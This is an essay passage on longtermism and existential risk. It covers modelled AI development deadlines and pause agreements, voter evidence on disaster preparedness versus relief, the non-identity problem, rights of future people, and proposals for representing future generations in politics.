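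A donor may need only the weaker claim. On the earlier figures, with a 5% return and a 2% yearly risk of losing the fund, saving for a century did about 14 times as much good. Spending now is therefore better if a pound achieves more than 14 times as much today as it would in a century. That could be true even if some other century matters more. It also doesn't follow from Parfit being right about the next few centuries, because a fund could wait for a better moment within them.

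### When AI moves faster than institutions

The pace of AI makes waiting harder to defend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, which proposes ways to control the speed of AI development. The project expects that, at full speed, AI would take only 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A fund that earns 5% a year would grow by less than 8% in that time. If the leading developers stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

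Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk of catastrophe close to 1% without delaying the developer by more than a year. The developer would have up to 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra 12. By then, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan infers from the project's judgements, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the research would take at least about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

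In Gan's main proposal, a developer begins with safety research alone and then repeats the development path it would otherwise have followed. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so after a year the same development work takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving more for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. These figures rest on the project's judgements rather than measurements, and 8% would still be a terrible gamble. But they show how much a year's delay could reduce the risk if people use it well.

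A pause also becomes harder to sustain as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between AI rivals and puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if they race, 6.7% if both comply with a 24-month pause, and 2.3% if they comply for 36 months. But over the first 24 months, the time a rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six. Each side then has less time to respond if the other cheats, even though staying in the agreement would still bring large benefits.

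On these estimates, the whole period from automated software engineering to superhuman AI, including a one-year delay, would fit into half of a five-year parliament. Governments would have to start negotiating an agreement, training inspectors and learning to monitor computing power before that period began. Someone who wants humanity to take its time over the next thousand years may therefore need governments to build the means of slowing AI within the next few years. The forecasts may be wrong, as many earlier claims of urgency were, so the best early measures are those that would cost little if AI advanced slowly, such as training inspectors and testing verification methods.

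## Why governments look only a few years ahead

Governments tend to put off spending that brings no visible benefit before the next election, such as training inspectors for an AI agreement that may never be signed. John and MacAskill write in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually work with time horizons of two to five years.

John and MacAskill sort the causes of governments' short-term focus into three groups, following earlier work by Simon Caney and by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. The first is gaps in knowledge, which hold back even officials who care about the future. The second is failures of motivation, which affect even well-informed officials. The third is institutional causes, such as elections and budget rules, which stop officials who have both the knowledge and the will to act. The groups overlap because institutions also influence what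 officials know and want.

### A stockpile that may never be used

Suppose a health minister is deciding whether to stockpile protective masks. A severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and the next election is four years away. There is a 92% chance that the masks will still be unused on election day, and a 55% chance that nobody will have needed the stockpile after 30 years, by which time the government will have replaced the masks several times.

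The minister may not know that the risk of a severe pandemic is 2% a year. After 20 years without one, the danger looks remote, although at that rate the chance of a 20-year gap is about two in three. John and MacAskill say that policymakers save effort by choosing what worked in the recent past, which is much easier to observe than the future. They suggest that some decision-makers may have judged the new coronavirus by the earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS, rather than by how fast it spread and what share of infected people it killed. A minister who reasons this way prepares for a repeat of the last outbreak or doesn't prepare at all. Some caution is reasonable, since nobody knows which pathogen will come next or how much the masks would help against it, but better information would reduce that uncertainty.

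A minister who knows the exact risk of a pandemic may still put off buying masks. Waiting one more year adds only a 2% risk of meeting a pandemic without them, and patients on this year's waiting lists need the money now. The same is true the next year. After ten such decisions, the country has run an 18% risk, which the minister might never have accepted as a single choice. John and MacAskill add that people favour their family, friends and community, all of whom are alive today, and ignore problems they cannot see.

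A minister who knows the risk of a pandemic and wants to stockpile masks still has to win elections. The masks take money from the current budget, and their benefit will probably come too late to earn the minister any credit. Opponents can call the unused stock a waste of money. The next minister can stop replacing expired masks and spend the savings on something more popular, leaving the stock useless when the pandemic comes. If voters expect this, they have less reason to pay for the masks. John and MacAskill call this the problem of temporal inconsistency.

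A better forecast would help a minister who misjudges the risk, but not one who fears losing office. How much that fear matters depends on what voters reward.

### Relief, preparedness and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with federal disaster spending in the three years before an election. They used data from more than 3,000 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time and allowing for national swings.

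Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle. The total rises to about $15 if the protection wears out at 6% a year and the interest rate is 4%. The standard error on the $7 figure implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the best unfunded project might save less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

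Healy and Malhotra's tests give little support to short-sightedness as the explanation, although their title refers to myopic voters. Relief in the last year before an election had a similar effect on votes to relief over three years, whereas voters who cared mainly about the immediate past should have rewarded the recent relief more. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris. Protection from extinction is also a shared benefit, so a government might win few votes for it even if the benefit were immediate.

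Opinion surveys suggest more public support for disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in a 2023 follow-up. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Support for each priority fell by a similar amount when respondents read arguments for the other, and prevention stayed well ahead.

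Gilens and colleagues also asked people to rate imaginary governors running for re-election. A governor who had spent more on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who had spent more on relief. Respondents knew the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums, on any subject, over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the comparison suggests that prevention is about as popular as other measures that legislatures put to a vote.

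Voters may like prevention but seldom hear about it. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, but in real life the news covers relief efforts and not routine flood-control projects. Low visibility cannot be the whole explanation, however, because clearing debris after a hurricane is highly visible and also won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data.

Politicians may also misread the public. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters continue to hear little about it.

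Voters' doubts about whether preparedness works could also matter. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Participants chose between imaginary parliamentary candidates with different disaster policies. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts. But when they learned how the policies had turned out, they valued preparedness that had limited the damage about as much as relief that had worked. Over six rounds, Hartmann found suggestive evidence that participants became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed.

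### Impatience or distrust

Voters who hear about a long-term policy may still prefer quicker results. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews investigated why in a 2008 experiment with Americans, reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). Participants read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Some read that without the reform, a crisis would arrive in five years, and others that it would arrive in 40.

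In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report that support for a reform was nearly 20% higher when its benefits were five years away than when they were further off. The delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government. Telling some participants that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out also shrank the difference significantly. People seemed to worry that the plan would go wrong, or that later politicians would spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people cared less about the future, or that they opposed the reform because they expected to die before it paid off.

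This conflicts with the broad consensus, reported by John and MacAskill, that impatience is a significant source of short-termism. The effect of the reassurance about bookkeeping is good evidence that distrust matters, because the researchers decided who received the reassurance. The evidence on trust in government is weaker, since people who trust the government may differ from others in many other ways. Jacobs and Matthews also had to measure impatience indirectly, partly through personal characteristics that other studies had linked to it, so they could have missed a modest effect.

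Social Security also pays benefits to the people who fund it, unlike a programme for the 22nd century. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) therefore tested delays of up to 100 years by asking 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of imaginary policies that would save British lives. They preferred earlier benefits throughout. People aged 55 and over were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would save lives in 100 years than one that would do so within ten.

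Barnfield found that support did not drop most sharply at the point where the benefits began to fall after a participant's own death, as it should have if self-interest were the explanation. This was true of both parents and people without children. The number of lives saved also mattered more to participants than the date, and they much preferred a policy that saved 100,000 lives in the far future to one that saved 500 within their own lifetimes.

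Jacobs and Matthews found that people doubt long-term promises. Barnfield suspects the same, though he did not test this directly. If he is right, evidence that later governments will keep a programme going will win over more voters than moral arguments about future people.

### Do elections distort budgets?

Economists have long suspected that governments raise spending or cut taxes before an election and deal with the cost afterwards, a pattern they call a political budget cycle. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, combined 1,037 estimates from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders do this to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results in which leaders appear to do it. Other reviews do find a small effect after correcting for selective reporting.

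Running a deficit may not help a government get re-elected. Brender and Drazen (2009), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, studied 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003. They found that deficits did not improve leaders' chances of re-election in any group of countries, and reduced them in developed countries and old democracies. Later work on high-income democracies has not reproduced these results, so the penalty for deficits is also uncertain.

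This research gives good reason to doubt that elections routinely push governments into reckless spending. It has less bearing on whether governments neglect distant dangers, because a government could balance its budget every year and still never buy the masks.

### What is special about existential risk

Most of the evidence on voters concerns floods, storms and pensions, which people know from experience. Day (2024) points out in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'* that people judge risks by what they have lived through, and that no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was.

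Day adds that large policy changes usually follow decades of research, and that existential risks may not leave time to gather that much evidence. Governments can learn some things from smaller disasters. They learned a lot about masks and vaccines from COVID-19, but much less about the chance of a pandemic that nobody survives.

Success in reducing extinction risk is also invisible to voters. When a river rises and a flood barrier holds, people can see what the barrier did. But if a programme halved the risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years would rise from about 90% to 95%. Voters would most likely see nothing happen with or without the programme, and its opponents could call it a waste of money for the whole 50 years. Voters could not learn from repeated successes the way Hartmann's participants apparently did.

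The benefits are also spread widely. Day describes humanity's survival as a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. A country with 1% of the world's population receives roughly 1% of the benefit to people now alive. Barrett and Schmidt cite a cautious estimate of about 10,000 future people for each person alive today. On that estimate, the country's present citizens are about one in a million of those who would benefit.

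A country's citizens may gain enough from reducing existential risk to justify the cost, as Shulman and Thornley argue for the United States. But a government that counts only the benefits to its own living citizens will spend far less than would be worthwhile for everyone.

### Leaving the cost to the next generation

Countries can at least bargain with one another and penalise those that refuse to contribute, but a generation cannot bargain with people who will live after it has died. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, writing about climate change, calls the result intergenerational buck-passing, in which each generation takes the benefits of acting badly and leaves the harm to later ones.

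Suppose each generation can accept a loss of 1 to spare the next generation a loss of 3. If every generation does so, each one after the first loses 1 instead of 3. But a generation's sacrifice helps only its successors, so each generation is better off by 1 if it makes no sacrifice, whatever earlier generations did. If every generation considers only itself, none makes the sacrifice and each one after the first loses 3.

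People who deal with each other repeatedly can often escape this kind of trap. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can refuse to help a neighbour who did no maintenance last year. Later generations cannot punish earlier ones, and as Düvel and Schmidt note, they cannot repay a sacrifice either. The first generation has the least reason to start, because it makes a sacrifice without having received anything. It also has to rely on later officials, who can easily undo its work.

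Real generations overlap, which makes the problem less severe. Parents care about their children, and young voters can expect to live with the consequences of today's decisions for decades. These ties are much weaker for people born 200 years from now.

Existential risk also differs from Gardiner's problem because a generation that neglects the danger may die from it, but buck-passing can still occur. Suppose a technology carries a 1% risk of extinction in each generation. Any generation could end the danger for good, but only by making a sacrifice it considers as bad as a 3% risk of its own extinction. If it cares only about itself, it will accept the 1% risk and leave the problem to its children, who will do the same. Over ten generations, the accumulated risk is nearly 10%.

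If the ten generations could share the cost equally, each would give up the equivalent of a 0.3% risk to escape a 1% risk, so all would gain. Government borrowing makes some sharing possible, since later taxpayers help repay the debt. But governments can also borrow to benefit present voters, and later people cannot vote on how the money is used.

### How far official assessments look

Official risk assessments can inform governments only about the period they cover. Britain's National Risk Register covers at most the next five years, while the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires estimates for the next 30 years.

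A constant risk of 0.2% a year amounts to 1% over five years but almost 6% over 30, so an official who sees only the five-year figure could reasonably prioritize something else.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published the first assessment under the American law. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade.

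The Act also requires the government to plan how it would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and to test the plan in an exercise. Such plans could save many lives after a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption, and might keep a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one, but they don't make the original disaster less likely.

Assessments that look far ahead can also be too infrequent. The Act requires a new one only every ten years. The AI Futures Project expects the transition to superhuman AI to take 18 months at full speed, so it could begin and end between two reports.

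## Whether people who may never exist can be wronged

Philosophers disagree about whether a generation wrongs anyone by passing burdens on to later generations or by causing extinction. Passing on burdens seems unjust to the people who bear them, but if the earlier generation had behaved better, different people would have been born. If it causes extinction, later people will never exist.

### Depletion and conservation

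An act can straightforwardly harm someone born long after it. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The careless person harmed the child, who would otherwise have walked through the wood unhurt. We can compare the two outcomes for the child because the same child would have existed either way.

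Large policies rarely allow such a comparison, because they gradually change who is born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so Parfit claims that anyone conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been someone else. After one or two centuries, he thinks, nobody living in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. The European Commission finds that more than a million babies may have resulted from its Erasmus student exchanges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*.

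Suppose a community must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. The people living in those later centuries would never have existed under conservation, so they cannot say that they would have been better off without depletion. Yet most people who consider the case think the lower quality of life is a reason against depletion. The non-identity problem is the problem of explaining that reason.

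Parfit describes two versions of the choice between depleting and conserving resources. Under Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as people do now. Under Lesser Depletion, they live much better than people do now, but not as well as the different people who would have existed under conservation.

The same problem arises when a policy kills people. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, discusses a wealthy society that chooses a risky energy policy to make itself slightly better off. Five hundred years later, toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people, none of whom would have existed without the policy. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that the choice was therefore not wrong, although he admits this is hard to believe. He compares the choice to not giving money that would save a distant child, which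 most people do not consider wrong.

Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would burden nobody. This answers Boonin's general principle well, but it does not settle how much a society must spend to prevent a leak, and most measures against existential risk are expensive.

The non-identity problem also matters less as the danger gets closer. If an official ignores a cracked waste container the day before it leaks, he or she harms people who already exist.

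### Three replies and what they cost

One reply is that whoever lives later will have rights, which people today can violate. Parfit thinks this explains only part of the objection to depletion. He recalls that after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had him at 14 wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. The man's early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have waived that right. Not everyone would waive it, so Parfit allows that rights may provide some objection to Greater Depletion. They provide none to Lesser Depletion, because people who live much better than we do have no right to live better still.

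Another reply is to compare outcomes regardless of whether they are worse for anyone in particular. Parfit's principle Q holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. On this principle, both kinds of depletion make the outcome worse.

Parfit supports the approach with a choice between two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables their children. The other would test women before pregnancy for a similar condition, which disappears if they wait two months to conceive. Each programme would lead to 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because waiting would have produced different children. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. He later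 acknowledged that many people take a middle position, that bad effects matter less if they are worse for no one.

Q implies that it would have been better if the man who wrote to *The Times* had never existed and his mother had later had a happier child. Parfit accepts this. A more serious limitation is that Q doesn't apply when the number of people changes. The total view covers these cases by adding up the wellbeing in every life ever lived. But it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

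A third reply changes the definition of harm. On the threshold account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action can harm people by bringing them into existence below a minimum level of well-being that they ought to have, such as the level at which they can meet their basic needs. It can harm them even if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Under this definition, nothing that leaves people above the minimum counts as harm. If the threshold is 50 on some scale of wellbeing, the definition does not distinguish between a future in which people live at 60 and one in which different people live at 90. It also implies that stealing a rich man's car does not harm him, because he stays far above the threshold. Its defenders can count both falling below the minimum and being worse off than one would have been as harms. But then there are two objections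 to cancelling the treatment for pregnant women and only one to cancelling the other programme, so the programmes are presumably no longer equal.

Parfit makes a further objection by imagining two women. Any child Sarah has will die at 40. Clare will also have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Both women would treat their actual child in the same way, so neither the child's rights nor harm to the child can explain the difference. The explanation has to mention the other child Clare could have had. This shows that rights and thresholds give an incomplete account of what makes such choices wrong, but they may still explain what is wrong with policies that leave people starving.

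### Three arguments for rights that bind now

Düvel and Schmidt begin their case for long-term governance with the premise that the basic rights of people without a vote matter now. They defend this premise in three ways for people not yet born.

Düvel and Schmidt argue first that rights do not depend on identity, since we say that all human beings have certain rights without knowing who they are. They hold that if we can reasonably expect later generations to exist, we have duties to respect the rights of those people, whoever they turn out to be. We have these duties even if future people have no rights today, because they will have interests that give them rights, and present actions can damage those interests.

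This argument assumes that rights protect interests. On the rival "will theory", a right is a power to demand or waive another person's duty, which nobody born in 2200 can exercise over people who died in 2100. Defenders of the argument must also explain why gratitude for being alive does not cancel the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person can have a legitimate complaint about an action without wishing it had never happened. That seems right for the victims of a toxic leak, who could be glad to have lived and still object to the carelessness that killed them. But the argument applies only if later generations will exist, so it cannot show that there ought to be any.

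The second argument, which Düvel and Schmidt believe is new, starts from the rights of living people. A couple has a right to have children but can reasonably use it only if society protects the basic rights of any child they have. Those rights include the child's own right to have children, which requires protection for the grandchildren, and so on without end. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to guarantee the "fair value" of political liberties only, meaning that people could really use them, and this argument extends his idea to the right to have children.

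This argument is the most useful of the three against extinction, because a catastrophe that might kill people's children makes their right less valuable now. But it may extend only to the next generation, because many couples would reasonably have a child who could expect a long, healthy life but no children of its own.

The argument also cannot ensure existential security. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in 100,000 a year. A child who lives for 80 years has less than a 0.1% chance of dying that way, a risk most parents would accept. If every generation accepted the same risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within 100,000 years. And if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without any violation of the right to procreate.

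The third argument draws on liberal theories of legitimacy, which hold that a policy is legitimate only if everyone it affects could reasonably be expected to accept it under ideal conditions. Today's policies affect future people, and we cannot expect them to accept violations of their basic rights. We have to imagine their reasoning because they are absent, but liberal theories already rely on imagined consent for people alive today.

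The test is demanding for climate policy or nuclear waste, but much less so for extinction, because it is unclear who counts as affected. If only people who ever exist count, a policy that ends humanity has to satisfy only those alive before the end. If possible people also count, every couple who decide not to have a child must justify that decision to someone who will never exist.

### Extinction without victims

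Parfit imagines that everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but makes them infertile. Human history ends when they die. Nobody loses years of life or suffers a violation of rights. On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so this ending is in no way bad.

The table compares this ending with the earlier cases, assuming that Lesser Depletion and the energy policy do not change how many people live and that their later losses exceed their earlier gains.

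| View | Lesser Depletion | Waste leak in 500 years | Long lives and no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting view | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Rights or threshold of harm | No objection | Objection | No objection |
| Principle Q | Objection | Objection | Does not apply |
| Total view | Objection | Objection | Objection, if future lives would be good |

A violent extinction is different because it has victims. If a pandemic killed everyone in 2200, billions of people not yet born today would lose their lives, and their rights are a strong reason to prevent it. But this reason is only slightly stronger than the reason to prevent a pandemic that kills 99% of them, because the people who would have lived in later centuries would never exist and so could not be wronged.

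A permanent tyranny would have victims in every generation. So anyone who relies on rights or thresholds could find it far worse than extinction.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and the views diverge widely on how much worse the second war is. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and the second also kills the remaining 80 million. If only present people count, the loss from the first war is 99 times as large as the additional loss from the second. On the total view, using the estimate of 100 trillion future people that Barrett and Schmidt cite, the additional loss is more than 12,000 times as large as the loss from the first war.

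That result assumes the survivors would rebuild and eventually have as many descendants as humanity would have had without the war. If fertility settled as low as Geruso and Spears project, the surviving 1% would have only about 1% as many descendants as the whole population would have had. The first loss would then be about 99 times as large as the second, even on the total view.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says two very different groups would share his judgement about the wars. Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements that never came. This second group need not count the interests of possible people, but it must believe that the greatest achievements are still ahead.

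### Good lives that never begin

In his last paper, Parfit tried to explain the loss in person-affecting terms. He argued that coming into existence with a life worth living is an "existential benefit", which is good for a person even though never existing would not have been bad for them. Under his "wide" principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit people less, even if the two outcomes would benefit different people. The thousand-year lives would therefore benefit those who lived them much less than humanity's survival would benefit the enormous number of people who could have followed. He concluded that increasing or ignoring existential risks would be similarly wrong.

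Critics can reply that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, and that nobody can owe anything to people who never exist. In a draft he submitted without a conclusion on 1 January 2017, the day before he died, Parfit answered that morality involves more than avoiding complaints, since we could do that by doing nothing. He argued that we also have reasons to do good, and that people we brought into existence could be grateful for their lives.

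Under both the wide principle and the total view, the stakes can become enormous, as in Bostrom's calculation about tiny cuts in existential risk, and Thorstad's objection to that calculation applies too. But Barrett and Schmidt point out that longtermism requires only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can limit, rather than a duty to do the most good possible.

Many people deny that it is a loss when happy people are never born, because they accept an asymmetry about having children. They think parents should not have a child who would be miserable, for the child's sake, but have no duty to have a child who would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that it is good to make people happy but neutral to create additional people who would be happy.

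If the asymmetry applies to the value of whole futures, it can imply that extinction is preferable. Parfit describes a flourishing population in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. Among 100 trillion people, there would be 10,000 such lives. If the bad lives count against the future and the good lives count for nothing, it would be better if humanity died out.

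Parfit rejects this asymmetry. He argues that if a life of suffering can be bad for someone who would otherwise never have existed, a happy life can be good for such a person. He allows that reasons against causing harm may be stronger than reasons to benefit people, but only to some degree. Even if each miserable life counted as much as a million happy ones, this future would still be worth having. A real future could contain far more misery, so people who give extra weight to suffering need to consider the future's quality as well as its length.

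A more modest asymmetry covers only duties, so one can hold that no couple has a duty to have children and still think that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. The threshold account explains well the duty not to have a child whose life would fall below the minimum. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account may give no reason to prefer a future full of excellent lives to one with no people.

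### Why the living need successors

Some reasons to prevent extinction come from what people already value. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He imagines a person who will live a normal life, but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also imagines humanity becoming infertile and slowly disappearing. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists the activities he thinks would then matter less to us. Medical research, political activism and building institutions are clear examples, but he suggests that art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex might suffer too.

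The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that the loss would be so great, because much of what we value for its own sake does not depend on anyone coming later. This is plausible for a good meal or a piece of music, but much less so for a cancer trial whose results would arrive after the last patient had died.

Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) gives four reasons to care about future generations. First, the value of many of our activities depends on them. Second, many of us love humanity. Third, extinction would destroy other things we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes. Fourth, they depend on us as we depend on them, which he regards as a form of reciprocity.

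In a review of the book, Greaves doubts that these reasons add much to the broadly utilitarian case. If they are that our own lives go better when we expect successors, they appeal to self-interest, and she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on this when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading. If the reason is instead that we love humanity, she thinks it describes our concern without justifying it. She adds that if we love humanity because future people matter, the justification is the utilitarian one.

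Her second objection is weaker than it looks, because people often have good reason to protect what they love, such as a language or a forest, without first showing that it makes the universe better. But someone without that attachment has no reason of this kind. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) presents these reasons as extra motivation that can work alongside moral reasons, and they seem well suited to that role.

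Attachment is a strong reason to prevent extinction in the next century but a much weaker one to prevent it in the distant future. Cancer research would lose most of its point if humanity were going to end in 2060, but hardly any if it were going to end in the year 12,000. People already know humanity will die out eventually, and they carry on. Attachment also does not require many successors. A few million survivors could keep languages, sciences and songs alive, so attachment supports the refuges that do badly on Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test.

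According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that people who create or speed up a means of extinction undermine human security, which everyone needs to live a life of value. Living people therefore have a complaint against a reckless weapons programme even if nobody uses the weapons. Her argument gives less reason to track asteroids, since nobody created that danger.

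### What the living have inherited

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), called society a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born", because its aims in science, art and virtue take many generations to achieve. He compared the living to tenants for life, who may use an estate but must not ruin it. He was defending inherited institutions against revolutionaries who wanted to start afresh, and the comparison can be used to defend unjust institutions as easily as good ones.

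The comparison with tenants is incomplete as an argument against extinction, because a tenant's duty to preserve the estate for whoever comes next does not imply that anyone must come next. Burke's idea of a shared project gives a stronger argument, since extinction would leave unfinished everything that earlier generations had begun and expected others to continue.

Some philosophers base obligations concerning the future on a duty to the past. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, living people must respect the valuable things their predecessors left to them and to later people, as well as their contemporaries' projects for the future. They must therefore not wilfully destroy the practices those projects depend on. Future people benefit from this duty, but it is owed to present and past people, so it holds even though possible people cannot complain.

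The duty assumes that the dead can be wronged. Parfit thought they could, and anyone who keeps a promise to a dying friend seems to agree. The duty is strongest against deliberate or reckless destruction. It would clearly forbid a government from risking human extinction to win a war, but it is less clear that a government would be wilfully destroying anything by failing to fund vaccine research. The duty also leaves open how much the living must spend, since most of the dead never asked for any particular sacrifice.

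Attachment and inheritance, unlike the total view, don't make the loss grow in proportion to the number of people who might live. They can justify serious spending on the dangers of this century, but not the enormous value that Bostrom's calculation gives to a tiny cut in existential risk. If people today could store something that would save humanity from extinction ten thousand years from now, attachment to their own projects would give them little reason to do it. A duty to hand on what earlier generations left would give them more reason, though probably not enough to justify a large sacrifice.

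## What it would mean to represent future generations

People who think they owe something to later generations often want those generations to have a voice in politics now. The Brundtland Commission gave the usual reason in its 1987 report to the United Nations on environment and development, which said that future generations "do not vote" and "cannot challenge our decisions" (quoted in Alemanno 2024, *Protecting Future People's Future*). But nobody can ask people who do not exist yet what they want, and political theorists disagree about whether anyone can represent them.

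### Authorisation, accountability and interests

Much of the debate uses concepts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. A member of parliament represents her town in the full sense if the voters have authorised her to act for them, can hold her to account afterwards, and can expect her to act in their interest. People born in 2150 cannot elect her, vote her out or tell her what they want, so at most she can act in their interest.

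It seems that someone can sometimes represent people who had no say in choosing them, as when a court appoints a guardian for a baby. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, early defenders of political representation for future generations, compared it in 1983 to the work of lawyers and trustees who act for the dead or for unborn heirs. But a court supervises the baby's guardian, and the trustee of a family fortune follows the instructions of whoever left the money, while nobody has left instructions for the representatives of people in 2150.

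In *Representing the Future*, Campos (2020) argues that political representation of future people is impossible, though governments can protect their interests in other ways. Representing people takes more than acting in their interest. An election binds representatives and voters to each other, but someone who claims to speak for the people of 2150 creates that constituency by making the claim, and can attribute any opinion to it. One campaigner might say that they would want nuclear power and another that they would want it banned, and nobody from 2150 could reject either claim.

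Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, draws on a distinction by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Voters can control representatives by threatening to remove them, or they can carefully choose people who already share their aims, as parents do with a nanny. Careful selection makes a representative more likely to serve future people well. But it doesn't give future people control, because living people do the selecting and future people can't dismiss a representative who turns out badly, as parents can dismiss a nanny.

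Future people cannot control those who represent them, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of representation. Zwarthoed distinguishes two reasons for representing them: it can lead to fairer outcomes (the argument from justice), and people deserve a share of power over decisions that affect them (the argument from democracy). If the aim is fairer outcomes, a representative only needs to act in future people's interest, and an advisory commission that achieved the same results would do just as well. But an unelected spokesperson does not give future people a share of power, because the spokesperson holds that power.

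### Proxies and trustees

Some theorists try to restore authorisation and accountability by finding living voters to stand in for the unborn. In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in the legislature for representatives of future people, elected by members of the environmental sustainability movement. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that environmental groups do not represent all the interests of later generations. Future people also need protection from engineered pandemics, for example, and a conservation society may have no view on those.

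Ekeli would instead give every citizen a second vote, to fill about 5% of the seats with candidates from parties founded to protect the future. This keeps votes equal, but the citizens who neglect the future on one ballot would also be voting on the other. Zwarthoed points out that they might choose whichever of these parties asked the least of them. Courts would also have to decide which parties were genuine. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, thinks all such schemes lose one democratic feature in trying to restore another. Dobson's scheme gives some people two votes and others one, and Ekeli's restricts which groups may stand for election.

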